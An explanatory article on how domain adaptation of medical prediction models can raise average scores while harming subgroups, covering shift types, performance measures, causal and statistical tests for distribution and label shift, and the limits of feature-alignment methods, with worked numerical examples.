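# Hidden bias and error after domain adaptation, and how to audit for it in medical and other high-stakes AI

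## What domain adaptation changes and what an average score leaves out

Domain adaptation adjusts an existing predictive model to people or conditions other than those its developers built it on. Hospitals need it because a model that reads scans or estimates risks well in one place often does worse in another, where the scanners, patients and record-keeping differ. Adjusting a model also takes much less data than building a new one. Developers often judge the result by a single score across all the new patients, but that score can rise while the predictions for some of them get worse. Auditors check for this by comparing the model before and after the adjustment, group by group, on cases with verified outcomes.

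A model's source domain is the population and conditions its training data came from, and its target domain is the population and conditions in which people will use it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x (an image, a set of blood results) and outcomes y (ill or healthy). By this definition, two hospitals with identical scanners are different domains if the disease is more common in one of them.

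Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, studied neural networks that screen emergency admissions for COVID-19 from health records at four hospital trusts of the UK's National Health Service. They tested models built at one trust (the source) at another (the target) unchanged, with a new cut-off for a positive result, and after further training on the target's patients. They had tuned every model to catch 85% of infected patients. At the Portsmouth trust, the unchanged models from other trusts caught 67% on average. With a new cut-off they caught 79%, and with further training they caught 80%.

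### Four ways to adjust a model

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The common form takes the old risk, expresses it as log-odds, and fits two numbers, a and b, to target labels, which are verified outcomes or diagnoses for cases from the target domain:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk)

Changing a moves all the risks up or down together, and changing b spreads them out or squeezes them. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found that recalibration is often enough when source and target differ little. When the predictors relate differently to the outcome in the target, the guidance favours re-estimating their effects, which takes more patients. All of this concerns regression models; the review found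 no updating methods for deep neural networks. Moving the cut-off, as Yang and colleagues did, is an even smaller change than recalibration because it alters who counts as positive but not the predicted risks.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on labelled data from the new setting. Developers can retrain the whole network, retrain only some layers, or freeze the network and train a small new output module. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans how to adapt an imaging model to a new hospital. The system offers these options only when at least five labelled cases are available. With 20 labelled images, the mean overlap between the model's outlines of organs or lesions and the reference outlines rose from 0.483 to 0.774 across ten transfers to new data, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

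Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Many of its methods train the model to represent images from both data sets in the same way while still predicting the source labels correctly. One technique adds a second classifier that predicts which data set an image came from, and trains the main network until the second classifier fails. The hope is that whatever predicts illness in the source data will then predict it in the target data too, but the procedure uses no target labels that could test this.

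Test-time adaptation happens during use and needs only the trained model and unlabelled incoming cases, which makes it attractive where source records cannot leave the hospital that holds them. Liang and colleagues sort the methods by whether cases arrive as a complete collection, in separate small batches, or as a stream from which the model keeps adjusting. Some methods recompute the averages that a network uses to standardise its internal signals, and others adjust its parameters to make its predictions more confident. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) compared twenty methods across seven types of imaging and found that no approach did best in all conditions.

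Much of the machine-learning literature uses "domain adaptation" only for the unsupervised kind. The wider sense is more useful to an auditor because any of these adjustments can help one group of patients and hurt another. Whether a method uses labels still matters in practice. A hospital that has recalibrated or fine-tuned a model has at least some verified target outcomes, whereas one that has used either label-free method may have put an altered model into service without checking any of its predictions against the truth.

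### How source and target can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between source and target in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y, p(x, y), can be written as p(x) · p(y | x) or as p(y) · p(x | y), so it helps to identify which factor has changed.

The distribution of inputs, p(x), may change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes population shift, where the patients differ in age, sex or genetics, from acquisition shift, where the scanner and protocol differ. In the paper's example, researchers train a prostate cancer model on scans of mostly younger men from a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner, and clinics then use it with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. Both shifts occur together, and the model may wrongly learn that image quality predicts cancer.

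Prevalence, or how common the condition is, may differ overall or within a subgroup. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a model from Duke University at Emory University. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory. Castro and colleagues warn that methods for harmonising data between sites can fail, or do harm, when prevalence changes.

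The relation between input and outcome, p(y | x), may also differ, so the same findings imply a different risk. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of models that forecast hospital occupancy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, admissions shifted sharply towards high-risk patients and people with milder illness stayed away, so the old relation no longer held.

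Finally, labelling practice may differ. Two hospitals may grade the same image differently, or one may rely on trainees while the other uses senior radiologists. Castro and colleagues see no clear technical fix for this apart from aligning or redoing the labels. Undertesting can also bias labels, according to *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), because an untested patient can be recorded as healthy.

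These shifts tend to occur together. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that an unmeasured factor that influences both the inputs and the outcome will change both p(x) and p(y | x). A visible difference in the patients is therefore a reason to suspect a hidden change in how their findings relate to the outcome.

### The measures, from one table

Suppose that a model assigns one of four risks to 1,000 patients in the target domain, of whom 100 are ill.

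| Predicted risk | Patients | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The decision threshold is the predicted risk above which the model's users act. If it is 10%, the 300 patients in the top two rows are flagged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should be based on medical consequences and never chosen to get the best statistic. In their example, a model that helps surgeons choose the operation for an ovarian tumour, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer.

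Sensitivity, the share of ill people the model flags, is 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity, the share of healthy people it does not flag, is 680 of 900, or 76%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, is 80 of 300, or 27%. Accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 760 of 1,000, or 76%.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were ill, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag 16 ill people and about 240 healthy ones, so positive predictive value would drop from 27% to about 6%.

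Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The model in the table is calibrated because 40 of the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40% are ill, and the predicted risks in the other rows also match the observed frequencies.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The table holds 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy person (100 × 900). The ill person has the higher risk in 65,700 of them and the same risk in 15,600, so the AUROC is (65,700 + 7,800) / 90,000, or about 0.82.

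This calculation uses only the order of the patients. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by 100. In the table, the highest risk would become 0.4%, so nobody would reach the threshold and sensitivity would fall to zero, but the AUROC would still be 0.82. In the Portsmouth results, the unchanged models and the ones with a new cut-off also had the same mean AUROC, 0.869, although one version caught 67% of infected patients and the other 79%.

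### What happens when groups are averaged

A subgroup is a part of the population that auditors analyse separately, defined by demographics, equipment or type of disease. A subgroup gap is the difference in a stated measure between subgroups. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis*, describe calculating it by splitting the data, computing the measure in each part, and comparing the results.

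The measure has to be stated because the answer depends on it. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that sorts German emergency patients by urgency. In the most urgent category it had nearly the same sensitivity for men (87%) and women (85%), but the positive predictive value was 27% for men and 16% for women. An auditor who compared only sensitivity would report almost no gap. (The share of truly urgent cases may differ between the sexes, which would by itself move the second figure.)

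Overall accuracy is the average of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by group size:

overall accuracy = w₁ × accuracy₁ + w₂ × accuracy₂ + …

where each w is a group's share of the patients. Take a population in which one group makes up 90% and another 10%, and an adaptation that helps the first and harms the second.

| Group | Patients | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 900 | 720 (80%) | 765 (85%) |
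| Smaller | 100 | 78 (78%) | 70 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 798 (79.8%) | 835 (83.5%) |

The average rises by 3.7 points even though one patient in ten belongs to a group that has lost eight. It could still rise if that group lost far more. The larger group has nine times as many patients, so each point it gains offsets nine points lost in the smaller one. A five-point gain in the larger group would therefore offset a fall from 78% to 33% in the smaller group, leaving the average unchanged.

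Overall sensitivity is also a weighted average, with each group weighted by its share of the ill patients. A group with 10% of all patients but 3% of the ill ones has a weight of 3%, so its missed diagnoses barely lower the overall figure.

Pooled AUROC works differently, because it also compares patients across groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write it as a sum over every pairing of a group a, which supplies the ill person, with a group b, which supplies the healthy one:

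AUROC = Σₐ Σ_b P(group a | ill) × P(group b | healthy) × P(ill person from a scores above healthy person from b)

If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data and have equal prevalence, comparisons within the larger group have a weight of 0.81 in the pooled AUROC, the two sets of comparisons across groups have 0.09 each, and comparisons within the smaller group have 0.01. If the AUROC within the smaller group fell from 0.80 to 0.50, the level of chance, that term would lower the pooled AUROC by 0.003. The cross-group terms would probably change too, in a direction that depends on the scores.

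The pooled AUROC can also be low when the model ranks patients well within every group. Suppose that in group A the ill patients all score 30% and the healthy ones 10%, while in group B the ill score 70% and the healthy 40%. Each group has a perfect AUROC of 1. But every ill patient in A scores below every healthy patient in B, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75 if the groups have equal size and prevalence.

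*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) points out that comparing the groups' own AUROCs does not solve this, because it ignores how ill patients in one group rank against healthy patients in another. In heart-risk scores from the Framingham study, Kallus and Zhou found an AUROC of 0.768 for both women and men. Yet men with the heart outcome scored above women without it 79.5% of the time, while women with the outcome scored above men without it only 73.7% of the time. If a clinic used such scores to allocate a limited number of appointments, women at real risk would lose their place to men who were not at risk more often than the reverse.

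### Three results that can sit behind a better average

In the worked example, one group gets worse. An average over hospitals can similarly hide losses at individual hospitals. Gu and colleagues tested several standard test-time methods, without any target labels, on ten transfers to new data, and each method reduced performance on most of them. With about a dozen labels per site, their own system raised mean AUROC on classification tasks from 0.810 to 0.837 over 13 transfers, but some of the replacement models still performed worse than the original. These results are for whole sites, so they don't show which patients within a site were worse off, but they suggest that harm from adaptation is common enough to look for.

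The gap between groups can also widen while every group improves. If accuracy rises from 80% to 88% in the larger group and from 78% to 80% in the smaller one, the gap grows from two points to eight. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of adapting a large pretrained X-ray model to eight diagnostic labels. The most elaborate had the best AUROC on all eight, including 0.855 for pneumonia against 0.791 for the simplest. It also produced larger differences between racial groups on pneumonia and smaller ones on lung lesions. The study adapted a model to new tasks within one data set, so it is indirect evidence about moving a model between hospitals, but it does show that the overall score was a poor guide to the gaps.

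A narrower gap between subgroups does not prove that domain adaptation worked either. In *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025) found that adaptation could reduce disparities between subgroups but often lowered performance. With their best image features, the technique that hides the data set's identity lowered the mean diagnostic F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 0.65 to 0.54. Auditors therefore need each group's results before and after adaptation, as well as the gap between groups.

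A model can also overstate risk in one group and understate it in another, so that the errors cancel and the average predicted risk looks right. A good AUROC does not rule this out. *Perioperative risk scores* notes that a model may separate high-risk from low-risk patients well and still give inaccurate absolute risks in specific subgroups.

### The order of an audit

The auditors first describe how the target population differs from the source and work out how those differences could make the chosen adaptation method fail. Next they collect labelled target cases in every subgroup that matters and measure the original model on them. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats the rule that nobody should update a model in new data before measuring how it performs there. The auditors then compare each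 subgroup's errors before and after adaptation, and check its calibration and decision threshold. If they find a gap, they look for its cause and choose a remedy that fits. The hospital decides whether to approve the adapted model only after these steps, then documents what it found and monitors the model in use.

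## Establishing how the target population differs from the source

An auditor starts by finding out what differs between source and target, and for which patients, because this affects the choice of adaptation method. If only the prevalence has changed, a light correction of the predicted risks may be enough. But the same correction can badly distort the risks if the real change is a new scanner, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*.

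### Putting the site into a causal graph

This step follows the approach that Schrouff, Harris and colleagues developed in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) to find out why a model that performs equally well for different groups at one hospital may not do so at another.

They start with a graph of three variables: the patients' demographic attributes A (age and sex), the diagnosis Y, and the model's inputs X. Arrows run from causes to effects. In a diagnostic task, age and sex influence which diseases people have and how their images look, and the disease also influences the image. They then add a site variable S, which records whether a case comes from the source or the target, and test which of the other variables it affects directly:

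- S → A means that the patients differ in age or sex.
- S → Y means that people of the same age and sex receive the diagnosis at different rates, because either the disease or the labelling differs.
- S → X means that people with the same age, sex and diagnosis produce different images.

A missing arrow means that some property of the source population also holds in the target. For example, if S has no arrow to X, the model's sensitivity and specificity in each group stay the same.

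To test for an arrow from site to a variable, one compares the variable across sites after accounting for its other causes. A raw comparison would mislead if, for example, the target's patients were older, because they would have more age-related disease even if the rate at every age were identical. Schrouff and colleagues train a classifier to predict the site from the causes, here age and sex, and use its output to weight the cases so that age and sex are distributed alike at both sites. They then compare the weighted averages with a t-test, over many random resamples of the data. Images have too many dimensions to compare this way, so for images they compare the outputs of a diagnostic model trained on the source.

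They also checked the tests on data where they knew the answer. When they compared the source data with itself, between 2% and 8.5% of the tests reported a difference, close to the 5% that chance should produce. When they discarded some of the younger acne patients, the tests detected the change in age and diagnosis and correctly found none in the images.

Their first real example is a model that sorts photographs of skin problems into 27 categories. Its training data, the source, was 12,024 cases from American clinics, and the target was 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point on the source and almost 13 on the target. The tests found all three arrows: the Colombian patients were older (a median age of 44, against 40 in the source), three of the 27 categories differed in frequency even after accounting for age and sex, and the images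 differed for patients with the same diagnosis. Part of the difference in images may come from the number of photographs per case. Among older women with one common benign growth, the median case had three photographs in the source and five in the target.

In the second example, a model predicts from health records whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source was the general intensive care units of a Boston hospital and the target was its cardiac units. The model did worse for people aged 45 to 64 than for other age groups in the source, and better in the target. An auditor who looked only at the size of the largest gap between age groups might have missed this change, because it was about 7 points in both. Here the site affected demographics, existing illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues think the underlying cause is the reason for admission,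 which the data did not include.

Most remedies correct for one kind of shift and assume that nothing else has changed, so they can fail when several shifts occur at once. For example, a model made fair on source data stays fair in the target if only the demographics change. In the intensive care data much more had changed. When Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups, the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the source but rose to 11.4 in the target. Another remedy keeps only the inputs that the site does not affect, but in this example no input qualified, so the model would have had no patient data to use.

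The graph is an assumption, and a wrong graph can attribute the difference to the wrong variable. The tests also lose power in small samples, so Schrouff and colleagues advise using them to find possible problems, not to certify stability.

### Testing prevalence in each group

An auditor can run simpler tests without drawing a graph. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used two of them on chest X-rays from several countries and found that every distribution they examined differed between data sets.

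To compare prevalence, they measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two outcomes, ill and healthy, it equals the absolute difference in prevalence. A two-sample proportion test gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the true prevalences were equal.

Suppose 60 of 400 older women at the source are ill (15%) and 50 of 200 at the target (25%). The distance is 0.10. The pooled prevalence is 110/600, or 18.3%, so the standard error is √(0.183 × 0.817 × (1/400 + 1/200)), or about 0.034. The difference is about three standard errors, for a p-value of 0.003. An auditor who tests ten groups should multiply each p-value by ten (the Bonferroni correction), since one of ten tests may well look significant by chance. The corrected p-value here is 0.03, which is still below the usual 0.05 threshold.

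With a tenth of the patients (6 of 40 against 5 of 20), the distance is still 0.10 but the p-value is 0.35. Such a test will often find no significant difference in a small subgroup because it has so few patients, so the auditor should report the counts and the size of the difference alongside the p-value.

The test needs verified outcomes and group membership at both sites. It should compare each group with the same group at the other site, because groups often differ within one site. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports significant differences in both prevalence and images between demographic groups within a single chest X-ray dataset. The test cannot show whether the disease is more common at one site or doctors there look for it more carefully.

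If the target population has no labels yet, auditors can estimate its prevalence from the model's outputs. These methods assume that ill patients look alike at both sites and that healthy patients do too, which is often what is in doubt.

### Testing the images

Comparing images pixel by pixel would be hopeless, so the tests first pass them through a neural network that condenses each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, for example, each chest X-ray becomes 512 numbers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how far apart the two collections of embeddings are:

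MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between source and target

The similarity of two images is close to 1 if their embeddings nearly coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the source, 0.62 within the target and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To judge whether that is large, the auditor runs a permutation test, which pools all the images, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the 1,000 random splits reach 0.12, the p-value is about 0.005. Images from the same examination, usually four in mammography, have to stay in the same group, because treating them as independent would produce false alarms.

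The test needs images from both sites but no diagnoses. It also needs group membership if the auditor wants a result for each group. Its performance depends heavily on the network that makes the embeddings. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks trained without labels worked best. With these networks, the test detected an average of 85% of the changes in the share of women using 250 test images, and all of them using 1,000. It missed even a fall from 44% to 25% women in one data set when the embeddings came from networks trained to classify images.

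A second test compares the model's predictions at the two sites instead of the images. It detects changes in prevalence well, whereas the image test caught fewer than half of them. But it is poor at detecting almost any other change, and found under 5% of changes in the share of women. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore run both tests, then try to identify the kind of shift. They estimate the target's prevalence, resample the source to match it, and test again. They attribute the difference in images to prevalence if it disappears, and to a change in the images themselves if it remains. With 1,000 images, this procedure correctly identified 95% of pure prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, and it has no category for a change in labelling.

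(MMD is not the only choice. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, got better results on retinal images by training a classifier to tell the two sites apart, at the price of having to train one for each comparison.)

A detected difference may also be harmless or caused by a bug. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) studied 460 liver scans from three scanners. They could identify the scanner from every kind of embedding they tested, with an AUROC between 0.86 and nearly 1, but how accurately they could do so did not predict how well a model worked on a new scanner. Cirrhosis made up 38%, 61% and 52% of the cases on the three scanners, so a model could gain accuracy just by recognising the scanner. One model's AUROC for cirrhosis on the third scanner fell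 from 0.73 to 0.17 when they removed that scanner's cases from training. When they looked for the reason, they found that a processing error had left the cropped liver image empty in 115 examinations. An auditor should look at some of the processed images before attributing a difference to the patients.

A final weakness is that a change confined to a small subgroup barely changes an MMD computed over the whole population. Testing each subgroup separately helps, but only for the subgroups the auditor has thought of. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called SHIFT to search for the others. The user sets a minimum subgroup size and a tolerable drop in performance, and SHIFT tests whether performance has dropped by more than that in any subgroup of at least the minimum size. It then looks for a few variables that could explain the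 drop. It needs labelled target cases but not a full causal graph.

SHIFT also splits the loss in performance into two parts. Suppose a model that predicts hospital readmission errs on 10% of patients without kidney disease and 30% of those with it, and that the share with kidney disease rises from 20% at the source to 50% at the target. The new mix alone would raise the error rate from 14% to 20%. If the target's actual error rate is 26%, the other six points come from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Adding more kidney patients to the training data might reduce the first six points but would not necessarily reduce the rest.

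### When prevalence changes within groups

Prevalence often changes by different amounts in different groups. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyzed how this affects an unaltered model. They assume that within each group, only the proportion of patients who are ill differs between the two sites, while the distribution of inputs among ill patients and the distribution among healthy patients each stay the same.

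Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same in every group. A fixed model's score depends only on the patient's inputs and group, so if the inputs of ill patients in a group have the same distribution as before, their scores do too, and the same share of them scores above the decision threshold. The same argument applies to healthy patients. A model with equal sensitivity and specificity across groups at the source (a criterion called equalised odds) therefore keeps that property at the target.

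Two other criteria generally fail. One asks for the same share of flagged people in each group (demographic parity), and the other for the same positive predictive value (predictive parity). Both mix ill and healthy people, so they depend on prevalence π:

share flagged = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

positive predictive value = π × sensitivity / share flagged

A hypothetical model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both group A and group B. Prevalence is 20% in both groups at the source. At the target, it is still 20% in group A but only 5% in group B.

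| Per 1,000 people at the target | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 50 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share flagged | 24% | 13.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The error rates are still equal across the two groups, but a flag is right two times in three in group A and less than one time in three in group B. If a flag leads to a biopsy, most biopsies in group B will be unnecessary.

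Could the share flagged stay equal by luck? Asiaee and Aryan show how narrow the escape is. Write d for sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a useless model. Setting the two groups' shares equal before and after the shift, and subtracting one equation from the other, gives

(change in prevalence in A) × d in A = (change in prevalence in B) × d in B

In the example, d is 0.70 in both groups, so prevalence would have to change by the same number of percentage points in each. Positive predictive value stays equal only if the odds of disease change by the same factor in both groups, because the odds that a flag is right equal the odds of disease times sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

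If a group's sensitivity has clearly changed at the target before any adaptation, this result implies that a different prevalence can't be the whole explanation. The auditor should look for a change in the images, the severity of disease or the labels.

It is much less certain how often the assumption holds in practice. Asiaee and Aryan's simulations match the theory, but they built the simulated data to satisfy the assumption. The assumption seems reasonable where exposure to a disease has risen and its appearance has not changed. It is doubtful at a referral hospital that sees more advanced tumours, which are easier to detect. It also failed in the Colombian skin data, where the images differed for patients with the same diagnosis and demographics.

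The guarantee also stops holding when someone adapts the model. In one simulation, Asiaee and Aryan chose new thresholds to bring the shares flagged in the two groups closer together. This worked, but the gap in error rates (the difference in sensitivity plus the difference in specificity) rose from 0.03 to about 0.15.

### When the sites label differently

So far the labels have counted as the truth. When the sites' labelling rules differ, a correct model can look wrong.

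Suppose a source hospital labels hip arthritis as present from grade 2 upwards, and the target hospital only from grade 3. Among 1,000 target patients, 100 have grade 2 and 50 have grade 3 or above. A model that has learned the source's rule perfectly flags all 150. By the target's labels, 100 of those are false positives, so the model's positive predictive value is 33%. After the target hospital fine-tunes the model on its own labels, the model stops flagging grade 2 and its positive predictive value rises to 100%. If people with grade 2 benefit from early treatment, fine-tuning has improved the metric by training the model to miss 100 of them. And if the stricter rule is common in clinics that mostly serve one group of patients, the harm will fall on that group.

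Such differences are common. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the diagnoses that software extracts from written reports often differ from those of radiologists. *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026) describes outlines of prostate lesions that reflect each site's own drawing protocol. *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition* found that studies of discharge after knee replacement differed on whether "nonhome discharge" included hospice care. Researchers can also introduce differences when they merge data sets. One of the two X-ray collections in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) has an "uncertain" label, which the researchers counted as negative. This is defensible, but it lowers the apparent prevalence in that collection.

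In *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a student thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ianatchkova (2026) defines annotation shift as a change in the labels given to patients with the same true state. The true state is usually unknown, so the shift can't be measured directly. A change in the labels of similar-looking images is only indirect evidence, because a new scanner can make the same disease look different.

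The thesis proposes a two-way test, which involves training one model at each site, running each on the other site's cases, and counting how often its predictions are above and below the labels there. In the hip example, the model from the lenient site will predict too much disease at the strict site, and the model from the strict site will predict too little at the lenient site. In simulations, changing the labelling threshold produced strong errors in opposite directions, while changing prevalence by a comparable amount produced weak ones. The thesis reports a similar pattern in real hip X-rays. Ianatchkova introduced the shifts deliberately in both cases, so we don't yet know how clearly the pattern would appear between two actual hospitals.

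Even in simulation, the test cannot always distinguish between causes. Small differences in the labelling rule look much like a change in prevalence, and a scanner that alters the appearance of the disease can produce the same reversal even when the labelling rule is identical. Telling these causes apart then requires outside evidence, such as biopsies, later follow-up, or one panel of experts reading a sample from both sites.

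### What to write down

The record of this step can fit on a page. It should distinguish "tested and found no difference" from "had too few cases to test", because a later reader will otherwise take both to mean that nothing changed.

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Data | Sites, dates, equipment, who was excluded, and any processing errors found |
| Patients | Size and share of each subgroup at source and target |
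| Prevalence | Ill patients and total in each subgroup at both sites, with the difference and corrected p-value |
| Inputs | Tests used, network behind the embeddings, number of examinations, and result overall and by subgroup |
| Labels | Who assigned them, from what evidence, by which rule, and how they handled uncertain cases |
| Gaps in knowledge | Subgroups too small to test, and causes that the data do not include, such as the reason for admission |
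| Conflict with the method | What the planned adaptation assumes has stayed the same, and any entry above that contradicts it |

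## How each adaptation method can raise the average and harm a group

To fill in the last row of that record, an auditor has to know what the planned method assumes. Methods that use no target labels cannot directly optimise accuracy on target data. They optimise a substitute, such as how similar features are across the two sites or how confident the predictions are. The substitute often improves together with accuracy, but it can also improve while the model becomes less accurate for one class of cases or one group of patients.

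### Feature alignment

Alignment methods train a network so that its features, the internal numbers from which it makes a prediction, have the same distribution in source and target. Some methods measure the difference with MMD, the statistic from the image tests above. Others use adversarial training, which sets the main network against a classifier that predicts the site. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced it, the main network trains on

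loss = error on the source labels − λ × error of the site classifier

where λ sets how much alignment counts. In each training step, the site classifier changes to reduce its own error, while the main network changes to increase it. A special layer between the two makes this possible. It passes the features forward unchanged, and multiplies the training signal by −1 on the way back. Nothing in the loss registers whether ill people in the target ended up among the source's ill people or among its healthy ones.

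Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this has a price when prevalence differs between the sites:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d_labels − d_features)²

Here d_labels is the distance between the two sites' outcome distributions, and d_features is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound holds whenever d_labels is at least as large as d_features.

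The proof takes three steps. The network computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions at the two sites cannot be further apart than the features are. Within a site, the distance between true and predicted outcomes is at most the square root of the error rate. The distance between the two sites' true outcomes is at most the distance between their predictions plus the distance between true and predicted outcomes at each site, so d_labels ≤ d_features + √(source error) + √(target error), and squaring this leads to the bound. If the features match perfectly and the model makes no errors at the source, all the unavoidable error falls on the target.

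Alignment can also fail when prevalence is equal. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, each source case has a single input between −1 and 0, and the upper half are positive. Each target case has an input between 1 and 2, and the lower half are positive. A rule that calls everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive classifies every case correctly at both sites. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 aligns them perfectly, since both then cover the range from 0 to 1. But every input that is positive in one is now negative in the other, so any model that classifies every source case correctly misclassifies every target case.

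In experiments with handwritten and photographed digits, Zhao and colleagues saw target accuracy rise within the first ten training iterations and then gradually decline, while source accuracy kept improving. A developer without target labels would not have known when to stop training.

### A worked case with two groups

Suppose an illness affects 20% of group A and 20% of group B at the source. At the target, it affects 10% of group A, which makes up 80% of patients, and 60% of group B, which makes up the other 20%. Overall prevalence at the target is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, the same as at the source. For the pooled population, d_labels is therefore zero, and the bound doesn't reveal that prevalence changed in both groups.

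Suppose the model flags 20% of each group at the source and makes no errors there. If a developer aligns each group's features at the target with the same group's features at the source, the model will also flag 20% of each group at the target.

| Per 1,000 people at the target | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 200 |
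| Ill and missed, at least | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged, at least | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The total number of people the model flags matches the total number who are ill, at 200. But in group B it flags only 40 people when 120 are ill, so it misses at least two thirds of the ill people in that group, even if every flag is correct.

The average can improve at the same time. Say that on the target's new scanner the unadapted model caught 90% of the ill people in each group and wrongly flagged 30% of the healthy ones, for an accuracy of 74%. The aligned model can reach 84%. Accuracy goes up from 72% to 90% in group A and down from 82% to 60% in group B, where sensitivity drops from 90% to 33% at best. (Overall sensitivity also falls, from 90% to 60%, so this particular harm would be visible to anyone who looked beyond accuracy and the share flagged.)

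For group B alone, the bound puts the sum of the source and target errors at 0.06 or more, while the table puts it at 0.40. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest, and the count is more useful to an auditor. After perfect alignment, the model flags the same share at both sites, so its two error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

Ordinary alignment matches the pooled populations, not each group. A perfect model could meet this weaker condition, because 20% of all patients are ill at both sites. But suppose the source also has four patients from group A for every one from group B, and the features reveal the group in the same way at both sites. Then matching the pooled features also matches each group's features, which leads to the same errors. Features often do reveal the group. Gupta and colleagues found that the adaptation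 method that worked best for their chest X-ray model also encoded race most strongly.

### Reweighting the classes before aligning them

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to any number of classes. Its method weights each source case by its class's share in the target divided by its share in the source, then aligns the target's features with this weighted source rather than the original one. If a class is three times as common in the target, each of its source cases counts three times. On 100 digit-recognition tasks with varied class shares, the reweighted version of adversarial training beat the original every time, by an average of 6.55 points.

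In the two-group case, the overall prevalence is 20% at both sites, so both weights are 1 and this repair changes nothing. It would need separate weights for each group. In group B, ill people would get a weight of 3 (0.60/0.20) and healthy people a weight of 0.5 (0.40/0.80).

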